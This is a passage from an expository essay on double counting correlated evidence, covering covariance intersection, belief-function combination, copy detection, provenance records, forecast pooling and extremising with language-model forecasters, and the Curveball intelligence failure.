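In a network, however, the correlation is hard to know, because nodes pass estimates to one another. Suppose cars A and B each estimate where a pedestrian is standing, with independent errors and a variance of 1. A sends its estimate to B, which combines the two and correctly states a variance of 0.5. B sends the result back. If A treats it as new evidence, A states a variance of 0.33, but the real variance is 0.56, because A's own measurement now counts for two thirds of the result. After ten messages in total, with no new measurement by either car, the stated variance is 0.007 and the real one is 0.53. A 95% interval then contains the pedestrian's position only 18% of the time. Radtke and colleagues point out that in larger networks an estimate can pass through several other nodes before it returns to its sender.

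Overconfidence of this kind also makes a tracker slow to respond to new measurements. In *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) simulated a car and a truck that track a van at a junction and exchange their estimates. Fusion that ignored the correlations did fairly well at first. When the van turned left, the fused track overshot the turn, because the filter's calculated uncertainty was by then so small that new measurements hardly changed its estimate. This was a single simulated run, but they describe it as typical.

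In principle, two nodes can keep exact records of what they have already shared and subtract it before fusing their estimates, but loops in the network make the shared part hard to identify. Radtke and colleagues have every node keep a record of its past errors and send it with each estimate. Because the record grows with every time step, they keep only the recent part exactly and use a worst-case bound for the rest.

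Exact methods can also be fragile. In *On Optimal Distributed Kalman Filtering in Non-ideal Situations*, Reinhardt, Noack and Hanebeck tested one that matches a central filter perfectly if every node knows which sensors the others have. They simulated 100 sensors and set the algorithm to assume 20 failures, but only 15 sensors failed. The average position error was 3.8 on one axis and 2.7 on the other, compared with 0.12 and 0.14 for a central filter. They added a correction that removes the resulting bias, but it requires a record of which measurements the sensors actually used.

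### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, combines estimates without needing to know how their errors are correlated. It is a form of conservative fusion, so if the input estimates don't understate their uncertainty, the combined estimate won't either, whatever the correlation.

Each estimate x comes with a covariance matrix P, which holds its error variance on each axis and the covariances between axes. The inverse, P⁻¹, measures how much information the estimate contains. For independent estimates, the information simply adds up:

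P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹

Covariance intersection first multiplies the two terms by weights that sum to 1:

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

It then weights the estimates themselves in the same way:

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The bound holds for any ω between 0 and 1, so the software picks the value that makes P smallest, usually measured by the sum of the variances.

Suppose one tracker has a variance of 1 along the road and 4 across it, and the other has 4 along and 1 across. On each axis, the independence formula gives a variance of 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. By symmetry, the best ω is 0.5, so covariance intersection gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6. Both methods give the same fused position and differ only in the stated uncertainty. Even the more cautious result, from covariance intersection, improves on using one tracker, because the sum of the variances along and across the road falls from 5 to 3.2.

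#### Why the bound holds

The error of the fused estimate in any direction is a sum u + v, where u comes from the first estimate and v from the second. Whatever the correlation between them,

Var(u + v) ≤ Var(u)/ω + Var(v)/(1 − ω)

To see why, subtract the left side from the right. The difference is

((1 − ω)/ω)Var(u) + (ω/(1 − ω))Var(v) − 2Cov(u, v)

and this is itself the variance of √((1 − ω)/ω) × u − √(ω/(1 − ω)) × v. A variance can't be negative, so the inequality always holds. With the weights that covariance intersection uses, its right side works out to exactly the variance in P.

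In the example with two trackers, the real variance on each axis is 1.44 if the errors there are fully correlated. Other patterns of correlation can raise the variance on the diagonal between the axes to 1.6, which is the bound. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove the general result for two estimates in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*: if the correlation is completely unknown, no fusion rule can guarantee a smaller bound. A method that reports less uncertainty must therefore either use information about the correlation or understate the error in some cases. The proof doesn't extend to three or more estimates. In their counterexample with three, covariance intersection gives a circle with a radius of 0.69, but a circle with a radius of 0.58 would enclose the region that the proof relies on, so a better rule may exist.

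If the second estimate is a copy of the first, then P₁ = P₂ and x₁ = x₂. The formula becomes P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₁⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹, so neither the estimate nor its uncertainty changes. The reported variance stays at 1 no matter how many times the two cars exchange their estimates.

### The cautious rule for belief functions

Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources, so it double counts shared evidence. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) offers an alternative that, like covariance intersection, leaves a report unchanged when it is combined with a copy of itself.

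His cautious rule works on weights. A report that puts a mass of 0.6 on "military" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted has a weight of 0.4, and a lower weight means stronger evidence. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights of reports for the same answer. Two copies of this report therefore have a combined weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which raises the belief in "military" to 0.84. The cautious rule takes the smaller weight instead. Since both are 0.4, the belief stays at 0.6. For more complicated reports, the rule first breaks them down into simple ones, then takes the smaller weight for each set of answers.

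When sources overlap only in part, the rule counts the shared evidence once but also loses some of the evidence they don't share. Suppose two offices both have the informant's report, which has a weight of 0.4. The first office also has a photograph with a weight of 0.5, and the second has an intercepted call with a weight of 0.7. All three items are independent and point to "military".

| Method | Combined weight | Belief in "military" |
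|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule on the offices' totals (0.20 and 0.28) | 0.056 | 0.94 |
| Each item counted once | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Cautious rule on the offices' totals | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The cautious rule ignores the call because the first office's total is already stronger than the second's. It also does nothing about conflict. If one report supports "military" and another supports "ordinary", it has no pair of weights to choose between, so it gives the same result as the ordinary rule.

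The rule also requires every report to leave some mass uncommitted, so it can't combine the reports of Zadeh's two doctors as they stand. Denœux thinks this is a mild restriction because real evidence is almost never fully conclusive. A more serious limit is that, despite its name, the cautious rule can commit to more than the ordinary rule does, as Denœux shows with an example. It therefore lacks the guarantee that covariance intersection has. This can happen only with reports that don't break down into simple pieces of positive evidence, and he considers such reports uncommon in practice.

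### What does caution cost?

If the two trackers with variances of (1, 4) and (4, 1) are in fact independent, covariance intersection doubles the variance unnecessarily. The overstatement is larger when the sources have the same strengths. Ten independent readings with a standard error of 10 metres justify a combined standard error of 3.2 metres, but covariance intersection still gives 10. On a single axis, the variance it reports is never lower than that of its best input. With variances of 1 and 4, the best ω is 1, so the software discards the second reading. Forsling and colleagues add that repeated use over many time steps can make the stated uncertainty needlessly large.

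The resulting underconfidence can also lead to bad decisions. A cautious system that treats three agreeing reports as one states 80%, which is below the building's 95% threshold, so it never acts. This avoids the 3 units of expected loss per building that overconfidence adds when the reports are copies, but it adds about 0.7 units when they are independent. Caution is therefore the better policy only when more than about 19% of such agreeing sets are copies.

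Knowing part of the dependence can recover some of the lost precision. Split covariance intersection divides each estimate's error into a part known to be independent and a part that may not be, and inflates only the second part. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, half of it independent, the combined variance is 0.75, compared with 0.5 under full independence and 1 under ordinary covariance intersection. The effective-number formula also gives 0.75 for r = 0.5.

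Inverse covariance intersection suits networks in which the dependence comes from shared information, such as the estimates that the two cars exchanged. It adds the two amounts of information and then subtracts the most that the estimates could have in common:

P⁻¹ = P₁⁻¹ + P₂⁻¹ − (ωP₁ + (1 − ω)P₂)⁻¹

Noack, Sijs and colleagues, in *Decentralized Data Fusion with Inverse Covariance Intersection*, prove that this is conservative for any amount of shared information. They also show that an earlier method with the same aim, ellipsoidal intersection, subtracts too little and can understate the error. The trackers with variances of (1, 4) and (4, 1) show what each assumption is worth:

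| Method | Stated variance on each axis | Condition for a valid bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independence formula | 0.80 | The errors are uncorrelated |
| Inverse covariance intersection | 1.18 | Dependence comes only from shared information |
| Split covariance intersection, half of each variance independent | 1.20 | The independent half really is independent |
| Covariance intersection | 1.60 | None on the correlation |

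The conditions in the middle rows are hard to verify. Two trackers that exchange estimates also share a motion model, and Forsling and colleagues show that the two kinds of dependence blend after a few time steps, so a method can't treat them separately. Someone also has to specify the split between the dependent and independent parts, and overestimating the independent part brings the overconfidence back.

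### Biased and faulty inputs

Covariance intersection's guarantee covers only unknown correlation, so it does not handle biased or faulty inputs. Every method in the table needs inputs whose stated errors are not too small. A constant bias of b adds b² to the mean squared error, so a sensor with a standard error of 10 metres and an unnoticed offset of 30 metres has a mean squared error of 1,000 square metres but reports 100.

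Covariance intersection can make the effect of a fault worse, because it gives more weight to the input with the smaller reported variance. Suppose a working sensor reports a variance of 4 and a broken one, which is 30 metres off, reports a variance of 1. On a single axis, covariance intersection gives all the weight to the broken sensor, so the result is 30 metres off, compared with 24 metres under the independence formula. Forsling and colleagues describe a variant that tolerates one input with an understated error by letting the weights sum to less than 1, which increases the reported uncertainty.

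Contradictions don't affect the stated uncertainty either. The formula for P contains the two covariance matrices but not the estimates, so two positions a kilometre apart produce the same P as two that coincide. Detecting a contradiction requires a separate check that compares the gap between the estimates with their stated errors. If both inputs share a bias, for example because they rely on the same outdated map, the estimates will agree and even that check will miss the bias.

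## Can a system tell repeated evidence from independent confirmation?

Covariance intersection guards against double counting by allowing for the worst possible dependence between sources. A system that could recognise copied reports wouldn't need that caution when its sources are independent, but the reports alone don't contain enough information to identify the copies.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two yes-or-no reports. Each is right 70% of the time, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and both reports are "yes". If the second report is a copy of the first, the pair warrants a probability of 0.70. If the reports are independent, it warrants

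0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.845

The system receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. The correct answers are 0.145 apart, so any single answer is off by at least 0.072 in one of the cases. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the expected errors in the two cases still sum to at least 0.145. For the building's three reports, the correct answers are 80% and 98.5%, so the unavoidable error is about 9 percentage points.

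A system that knows how common copying is can still be calibrated on average, but its number would be wrong for both the copies and the independent reports, as with the 86% label for the mixed set of buildings. The system also has to get the share of copies from a source other than the two reports.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara measured the damage in an experiment with language-model agents. He invented companies whose true quarterly revenue had a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and wrote memos whose totals differed from the true figure by an error with a standard deviation of 50. Each memo gave one segment's sales directly, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, so a small language model had to work out the total. Because the companies were fictional, the model couldn't know the answer from its training.

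For each of 300 companies, Bara collected up to 32 revenue estimates from the same memo and combined them with two formulas, one that treated the estimates as independent and one that accounted for the shared memo. With the independence formula, the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true revenue fell from 94.0% for one estimate to 26.3% for 32. At 32 estimates, the real error was 5.5 times the stated error. With the other formula, the share stayed between 85% and 94%.

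He then fixed the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, coverage was 40% using the formula that assumes independence and 86% using the formula that accounts for the shared memo. With 16 separate memos, both formulas reached 92.7%. So the overconfidence came from the estimates' shared origin, not from their number alone.

The better formula still fell short of 95% because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread the same memo. The formula assumed that each reading would bring new mistakes, which averaging would remove. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.719, using 100 other companies. By the effective-number formula, 32 readings are worth 2.8 independent reports if they share only the memo, but 1.2 once the correlation between their errors is included.

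Adding this correlation restored coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara calls this correction exploratory because he tried it only after the simpler formula had failed. He also tested only one model and one kind of memo, so the 0.719 figure may not carry over to other tasks. Still, a complete list of which agent read which document would not have been enough here, because the agents also used the same model to read them.

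### Does the wording give copies away?

Some systems try to remove duplicates by comparing texts. They convert each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then group the reports whose embeddings are close and count each group once. Bara tested this method on 200 companies with four reports each. The four reports came from either a single memo or four different ones, and their written explanations used either similar or different wording.

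Changing the reports' wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Drawing the reports from four memos instead of one raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. When all four reports came from one memo, different wording cut coverage by 12.5 percentage points, because the method treated copies as independent evidence. Adjusting the similarity threshold didn't solve the problem, because at every setting the method either merged at least 85% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 85% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

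However, the test's design made this result almost inevitable. A program wrote the explanations from fixed templates without using the estimates or the original reasoning, so the text contained no trace of the memo. Real copies often keep an odd phrase or a misspelt name, and Bara accepts that similarity can be useful evidence of a common origin. His test shows that rewording can defeat the method, but not how often it does so in practice. Language models have made rewording much easier, which is a reason to expect more of it.

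### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

A history of reports on many questions provides much better evidence. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start from the fact that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources that have had no contact will often agree on the right answer but rarely on the same wrong one.

Let ε be the sources' error rate, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Each question multiplies the odds that one source copies the other by a factor that follows from their model:

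| What the two sources give | Factor | With ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 1 − c + c/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 1 − c + cn/ε | 400 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

If the probability of copying starts at 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 99%. A shared mistake raises it less when mistakes are common. In an example about US state capitals in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources are each wrong 80% of the time and there are 50 possible wrong answers. One shared false capital multiplies the odds of copying by 49.

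To apply this, a program has to identify the wrong answers, which requires identifying the copiers. Dong and colleagues' program alternates between the two problems until the results stop changing. In their small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied a third with a few changes. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. The program first estimates an 87% probability of copying between the two independent sources, because they agree on three researchers. After it works out which answers are probably right, that probability drops to 18%, while the probabilities for the copiers stay above 95%. A version that also estimates each source's accuracy gives the correct employer for all five researchers.

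Copy detection was also tested on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books. For 100 of the books, the results were checked against the covers. A majority vote gave the right authors for 71 of these. Detecting which shops had copied from others raised this to 83, and estimating each shop's accuracy as well raised it to 87.

The method needs sources that have answered many of the same questions. Only 2,916 of the roughly 385,000 pairs of bookshops (less than 1%) had ten or more books in common.

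A single urgent yes-or-no question gives much weaker evidence of copying. Suppose two reports call the building "military" and nobody knows yet whether it is. With the same ε and c, independent sources agree 68% of the time, and a copier agrees with its source 94% of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.4, raising the probability from 20% to 26%. A record of past cases helps slowly, because a yes-or-no question has just one wrong answer, so a shared mistake multiplies the odds by 4.2 instead of 400. For a real copier, it takes an average of about 16 past questions with known answers to raise the probability from 20% to 95%. The record doesn't help if two offices that normally work separately relied on the same informant this time.

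*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that shared mistakes don't reveal copying when the source being copied is good, because there are few mistakes to share. If the sources are right 99% of the time, a hundred shared right answers only about double the odds of copying. This is a problem for high-stakes work because copies of a normally reliable source would pass as independent on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

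Deliberate copiers can also escape detection by copying only some of their values. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues counted how many colluding sources it took to make one false value win against 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 failed when they copied everything from one another. It took about 500 when they copied 80% of their other values, but only six when they copied half and filled in the rest at random.

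#### Shared mistakes without copying

Sources can make the same mistakes without copying each other's answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of that excess is probably because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But that can't easily explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

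That comparison needed an answer key, but Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, proved some shared errors without one. They gave pairs of models contradictory claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, and had the models judge each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as agreement on the truth without the key.

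The check needs no historical data, so an analyst could run it on an urgent question by asking each model about both answers. A contradiction would be informative, but the lack of one wouldn't show that the models are right.

### What can a provenance record prove?

The more direct remedy is to record each report's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it was derived from. If the record shows that two offices only relayed a third office's report about the building, the system can count that report once, without guessing from wording or past mistakes whether the reports are independent.

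A record can prove a shared origin in this way, but it can't rule one out. Bara points out that separate datasets may sample the same population, separate sensors may be affected by the same environmental noise, and separate documents may rely on a source that neither cites. A language model's training is also a source of information. A model asked to paraphrase a document may correct or extend it using what it learned in training, and a record that lists only the document won't show this.

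Using models from different developers doesn't stop their errors from being correlated. Gorbett and colleagues also judged claims with simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But with both types they tried, this pairing changed the share of false claims that both models accepted by less than one percentage point.

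*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves that when agents all depend on the same internal representation of the items they judge, even unlimited data on their outputs can't distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. In the paper's example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to a conference. The pattern of nominations is equally consistent with human experts accepting all 200 or none, so somebody has to judge actual papers to find out whether the consensus is correct.

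Records are also often incomplete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records in language-model agents, finds that systems often log sources or tool calls but rarely also trace information across several agents or protect the records against tampering. Software can try to reconstruct missing links from quotations, publication dates and similarities between texts. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) note in *LaunderBench* that each of these clues can be absent or wrong, so the reconstructed record is an estimate.

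People may falsify records too. If a system gives more weight to independent evidence, a source gains influence by hiding where its information came from. Bara raises this as an open problem and doesn't test it. He also notes that some honest sources can't disclose where they got their information. A journalist, for example, might want to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. Cryptographic proofs might make this possible, but he leaves their design to future work.

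Jiao and colleagues had one model label whether the web pages behind a claim were independent, then had cheaper models write answers from a briefing and that label. Every claim came from a single weak source. The cheaper models presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases when the label wrongly called the pages independent, and in none of 236 when the label was right. Correct information about the sources also has to be in a form the answering model can use. One model still presented 22 of 30 weak claims as established when given the full map of citations, but none when given the conclusion drawn from that map.

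How reliable a record of origins must be depends on how much confidence is needed to act. Suppose the record lists separate origins for the building's three reports, but in some share of such cases the reports are copies of one. Copies always agree, while three independent reports all agree only 52% of the time, so hidden copies make up a larger share of the unanimous sets than of all sets. If more than about 11% of all sets recorded as having separate origins are hidden copies, three reports of "military" no longer justify 95% confidence.

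## Does averaging judgments cure overconfidence?

Averaging is the simplest way to avoid double counting when nobody knows where the reports came from. Each source gives a probability, and the system takes the mean. If three offices hold copies of the same report and each gives 80%, the average is 80%, and more copies won't change it.

There are two common ways to average. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose one analyst gives the building a 60% chance of being a military site and another gives it 95%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 77.5%. The analysts' odds are 1.5 to 1 and 19 to 1, and the logarithmic pool takes their geometric mean, which is 5.3 to 1, or 84%. This differs from Bayes' rule for independent evidence, which adds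 the log-odds rather than averaging them.

The pools also treat zeros differently. For Zadeh's two doctors, the linear pool gives 0.495 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.01 to the tumour, which preserves the doctors' agreement that a tumour is unlikely. In the logarithmic pool, a zero from either doctor rules out a diagnosis, so the tumour is the only diagnosis left and gets a probability of 1, as it does under Dempster's rule.

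### Why averages of good forecasts are too cautious

Suppose two calibrated forecasters both start from 0.5, study some evidence and say 0.8. The right combined probability is 0.8 if they studied the same evidence and 0.94 if they studied independent evidence, as with the two independent reports about the building. Both pools give 0.8 in either case, so they are right only when the evidence is the same. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest forecast in it.

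Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average (a linear pool) of differing calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, and its probabilities are not extreme enough.

A short calculation shows why. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two forecasts, p their average, and y the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Among the cases where a calibrated forecaster says p₁, a share p₁ come true, so over many cases the mean of p₁y equals the mean of p₁². The same holds for p₂. If the average were calibrated too, the mean of py would equal the mean of p². But

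mean of py − mean of p² = ¼ × mean of (p₁ − p₂)²

The right side is positive unless the two forecasts are always identical, so outcomes vary more strongly than the average does. On the whole, high averages are too low and low averages are too high.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the size of the effect. A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p). The pool's actual score is better than its probabilities imply by twice the expected disagreement, meaning the variance of the members' forecasts around their average. Suppose the two forecasters always say either 0.8 or 0.2 and use separate evidence. They disagree in 32% of cases, with a variance of 0.09, so the expected disagreement is 0.029. The average's probabilities imply a Brier score of 0.189, but its actual score is 0.131.

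*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the analysis to quantities. Two independent readings of the building's position might each have a standard error of 10 metres. Averaging their probability distributions gives a variance of 100 plus a quarter of the squared distance between the readings, which comes to 150 square metres on average. The midpoint's actual error variance is 50, so averaging overstates the uncertainty. Its advantage over covariance intersection is that the stated uncertainty grows when the readings conflict. If they are a kilometre apart, the averaged distribution's standard deviation rises to 500 metres.

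### When the average stays overconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting's result starts from calibrated forecasters. If the members are overconfident, the same algebra gives

overconfidence of the average = mean overconfidence of the members − 2 × expected disagreement

where overconfidence is the Brier score earned minus the score that the stated probabilities imply. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence only as far as the members disagree.

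Suppose two forecasters each give a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05 but are right only 80% of the time. Each has an overconfidence of 0.135. If their evidence is separate, they disagree often enough that averaging their forecasts cuts this to 0.005. When both say 0.95, they are right 94% of the time, so the average is almost exactly correct. If they rely on the same evidence, they never disagree, and the average is as overconfident as they are. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, similarly warns that a linear pool (a weighted average of forecasts) may remain overconfident if the experts are overconfident and too alike.

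Averaging helps most when people exaggerate in different directions and least when sources share an origin. In the second case, the same evidence may also be counted twice.

### Extremising

Since averages of good forecasts are often too cautious, many researchers push them further from 0.5. This is extremising. A common version multiplies the mean log-odds by a factor a:

log-odds of the result = a × mean log-odds of the forecasts

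With a = 2, two forecasts of 0.8 become 0.94. Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a more flexible correction, which passes the linear pool through a curve based on the beta distribution.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why this helps. One reason is that forecasters hold partly different information, as in the example. The other is that random errors are lopsided near the ends of the scale. Someone who should say 0.98 can err upwards by at most 0.02 but downwards by much more, so errors pull the mean towards 0.5. They note that this second effect doesn't apply to the median or, arguably, to the mean of the log-odds.

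Forecasting data supported extremising. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, built an aggregator with a single parameter for how strongly it extremises, and tested it on forecasts from over 1,300 experts. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared different orders of recalibrating and averaging forecasts. The best of their simpler models recalibrated each person's forecasts and then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of simple averaging, and it did better on 86% of the individual problems. That gain includes the effect of correcting each person's miscalibration, so it doesn't measure the benefit of extremising alone.

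*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, objects that the factor is an extra free parameter. The building's three reports show how much depends on it. The table uses the correlation model of Shao and colleagues for three reports of "military", each 80% reliable:

| Relation between the reports | Probability warranted | Correct factor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98.5% | 3 |
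| Correlation of 0.3 | 90% | 1.6 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Copies of one report | 80% | 1 |

The correct factor here is the effective number of sources. A factor of 1.73, which some forecasting systems use, gives 92% in every row, which is too low for independent reports and too high for the other three rows. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) likewise find that the best amount of extremising varies with how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

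A factor tuned on one group can therefore make forecasts less accurate in another. For the two forecasters who say 0.8 or 0.2, a factor of 2 improves the Brier score from 0.131 to 0.118 if their evidence is separate. If they share their evidence, the same factor worsens the score from 0.160 to 0.180, because the adjusted forecast gives 94% to an answer that is right 80% of the time.

The correction can also push the average in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) points out that it should move the average away from the prior probability, which need not be 0.5. In the earlier example, two sources each state 31% when only 10% of buildings are military sites. Pushing 31% away from 0.5 with a factor of 2 lowers it to 16%, while pushing it away from the prior with the same factor raises it to the correct 64%.

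### Pools of language models

Experiments with language models show both kinds of error. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues used part of ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, to test a system that searches the web ten times per question. A single run had a Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1140. Extremising that mean by a fixed factor of 1.73 improved the score to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had brought.

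Ten runs of one system presumably share much of their evidence, so differences in their evidence are unlikely to explain all of this. Alur and colleagues saw that the system's forecasts clustered away from 0 and 1, and extremising also corrects this hedging. An extremising factor fitted to past forecasts therefore reflects both how cautious the individual forecasts are and how little evidence they share.

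Their results also show that such a correction transfers poorly. It scored 0.1071 when fitted to other questions from the same benchmark, but 0.1104 when fitted to a different benchmark, which kept only about half the improvement over the plain mean. The best factor was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The first factor turns an average of 80% into 96%, above the building's 95% threshold, while the second turns it into 92%, below the threshold.

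In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found the opposite problem. He asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about prediction-market questions without letting them search. To rule out memorised answers, he tested the pools on 94 questions settled after the models' training data ended. The linear pool's Brier score was 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering "50%" every time. Its AUC was 0.498, so it separated true statements from false ones no better than chance, yet its probabilities were far enough from 50% to worsen its score substantially. The logarithmic pool did even worse. Extremising would probably have worsened the scores further.

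Douven also trained a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, on 160 earlier questions. It scored 0.241, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the combined forecast. Tuning on earlier questions is risky because the models' training data may contain some of the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions settled before its training cutoff and 44% of those settled later. A factor fitted to the first group would make forecasts for the second much too confident.

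Access to evidence probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because averaging can't supply information that none of the models has. On 64 prediction markets that closed during a live test, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it.

#### Pairs and larger pools

The largest comparison, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), covers 70 language-model forecasters and 1,121 pairs. In 66% of pairs, the simple mean of the two forecasters' predictions had a better Brier score than either forecaster alone. This fits the theory that disagreement improves the average's accuracy.

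Learning the weights from past questions raised this figure to 96%. The learned weights didn't have to add up to 1, so the rule could also scale all the probabilities up or down. Peng and colleagues concluded from a control test that correcting each model separately couldn't generally explain the gains. The linear pool did better than the logarithmic pool, as in Douven's study. With learned weights, the linear pool was at least as well calibrated as the strongest single model in its group for 69% of pairs, compared with 26% for the logarithmic pool. Murphy (2026) likewise found in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that averaging log-odds over repeated runs didn't consistently beat averaging probabilities.

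Adding more models to a pool helped little. Peng and colleagues looked for pools of weaker models that could match the strongest model in the same group. They found such a pool in 11 of 16 groups using two models, 12 using three, and 11 using four or five.

Correlated errors are one likely reason. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models. That figure overstates how much evidence the models share, because each error is the difference between forecast and outcome, and the outcome is the same for all of them. By the same measure, the two forecasters with entirely separate evidence would have a correlation of 0.64. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging does not remove a bias they share.

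Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested which forecasts are worth adding. They tried all 101 permitted ways to divide five forecasts per question among five models. The best combination used four models. Leaving out Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate model on its own, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, because the test used 113 questions and the results have no confidence intervals.

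#### Keeping the forecasts separate

A less accurate forecaster can improve a pool if its errors differ from the others' errors. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combined forecasts from four language models with outside forecasts from markets, human crowds and statistical methods on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the calibrated outside forecast. But adding the models to that forecast with learned weights improved it by 3.4%.

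That benefit shrank when the models saw the outside forecast first. The largest possible improvement in Brier score from combining the forecasts fell from 0.00153 to 0.00072. An organisation that circulates a draft probability before asking for opinions may lose information in the same way.

Alur and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a language model that read all ten forecasts and wrote its own. It scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean's 0.1140. Another version looked for points where the forecasts disagreed, searched for evidence to settle them, and replaced the mean only when its confidence in the revision was high. It scored 0.1125.

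## What have intelligence services learned about combining sources?

Intelligence analysts combined second-hand and contradictory reports long before software did, and official inquiries have examined some of their mistakes. The best-documented case is an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by US intelligence agencies, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no mobile laboratories, though reports of such laboratories had done the most to persuade the analysts.

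### A hundred reports from one man

In 2002, a US intelligence estimate said that Iraq "has" biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had said that it could have them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, from a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces the 2002 judgment largely to one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed its notes to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

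Curveball accounted for about 97% of the reports on mobile facilities, yet the estimate attributed its judgment to multiple sources. Three other people had provided one report each. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged one of them a fabricator, and the DIA issued a warning about him in May 2002. But it didn't recall his report, which was back in use by July. Another withdrew his claim in 2003, and US agencies never learned who the third was.

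A file like this can mislead any method that adds up evidence. If each of 100 reports raised the odds by only 10%, treating them as independent would multiply the odds by almost 14,000. Nobody made this calculation in 2002, but the Commission thought a steady flow of reports had a similar effect on readers of the president's daily briefing. Analysts often couldn't correct for this effect, because CIA reports didn't show whether a series came from one source or several.

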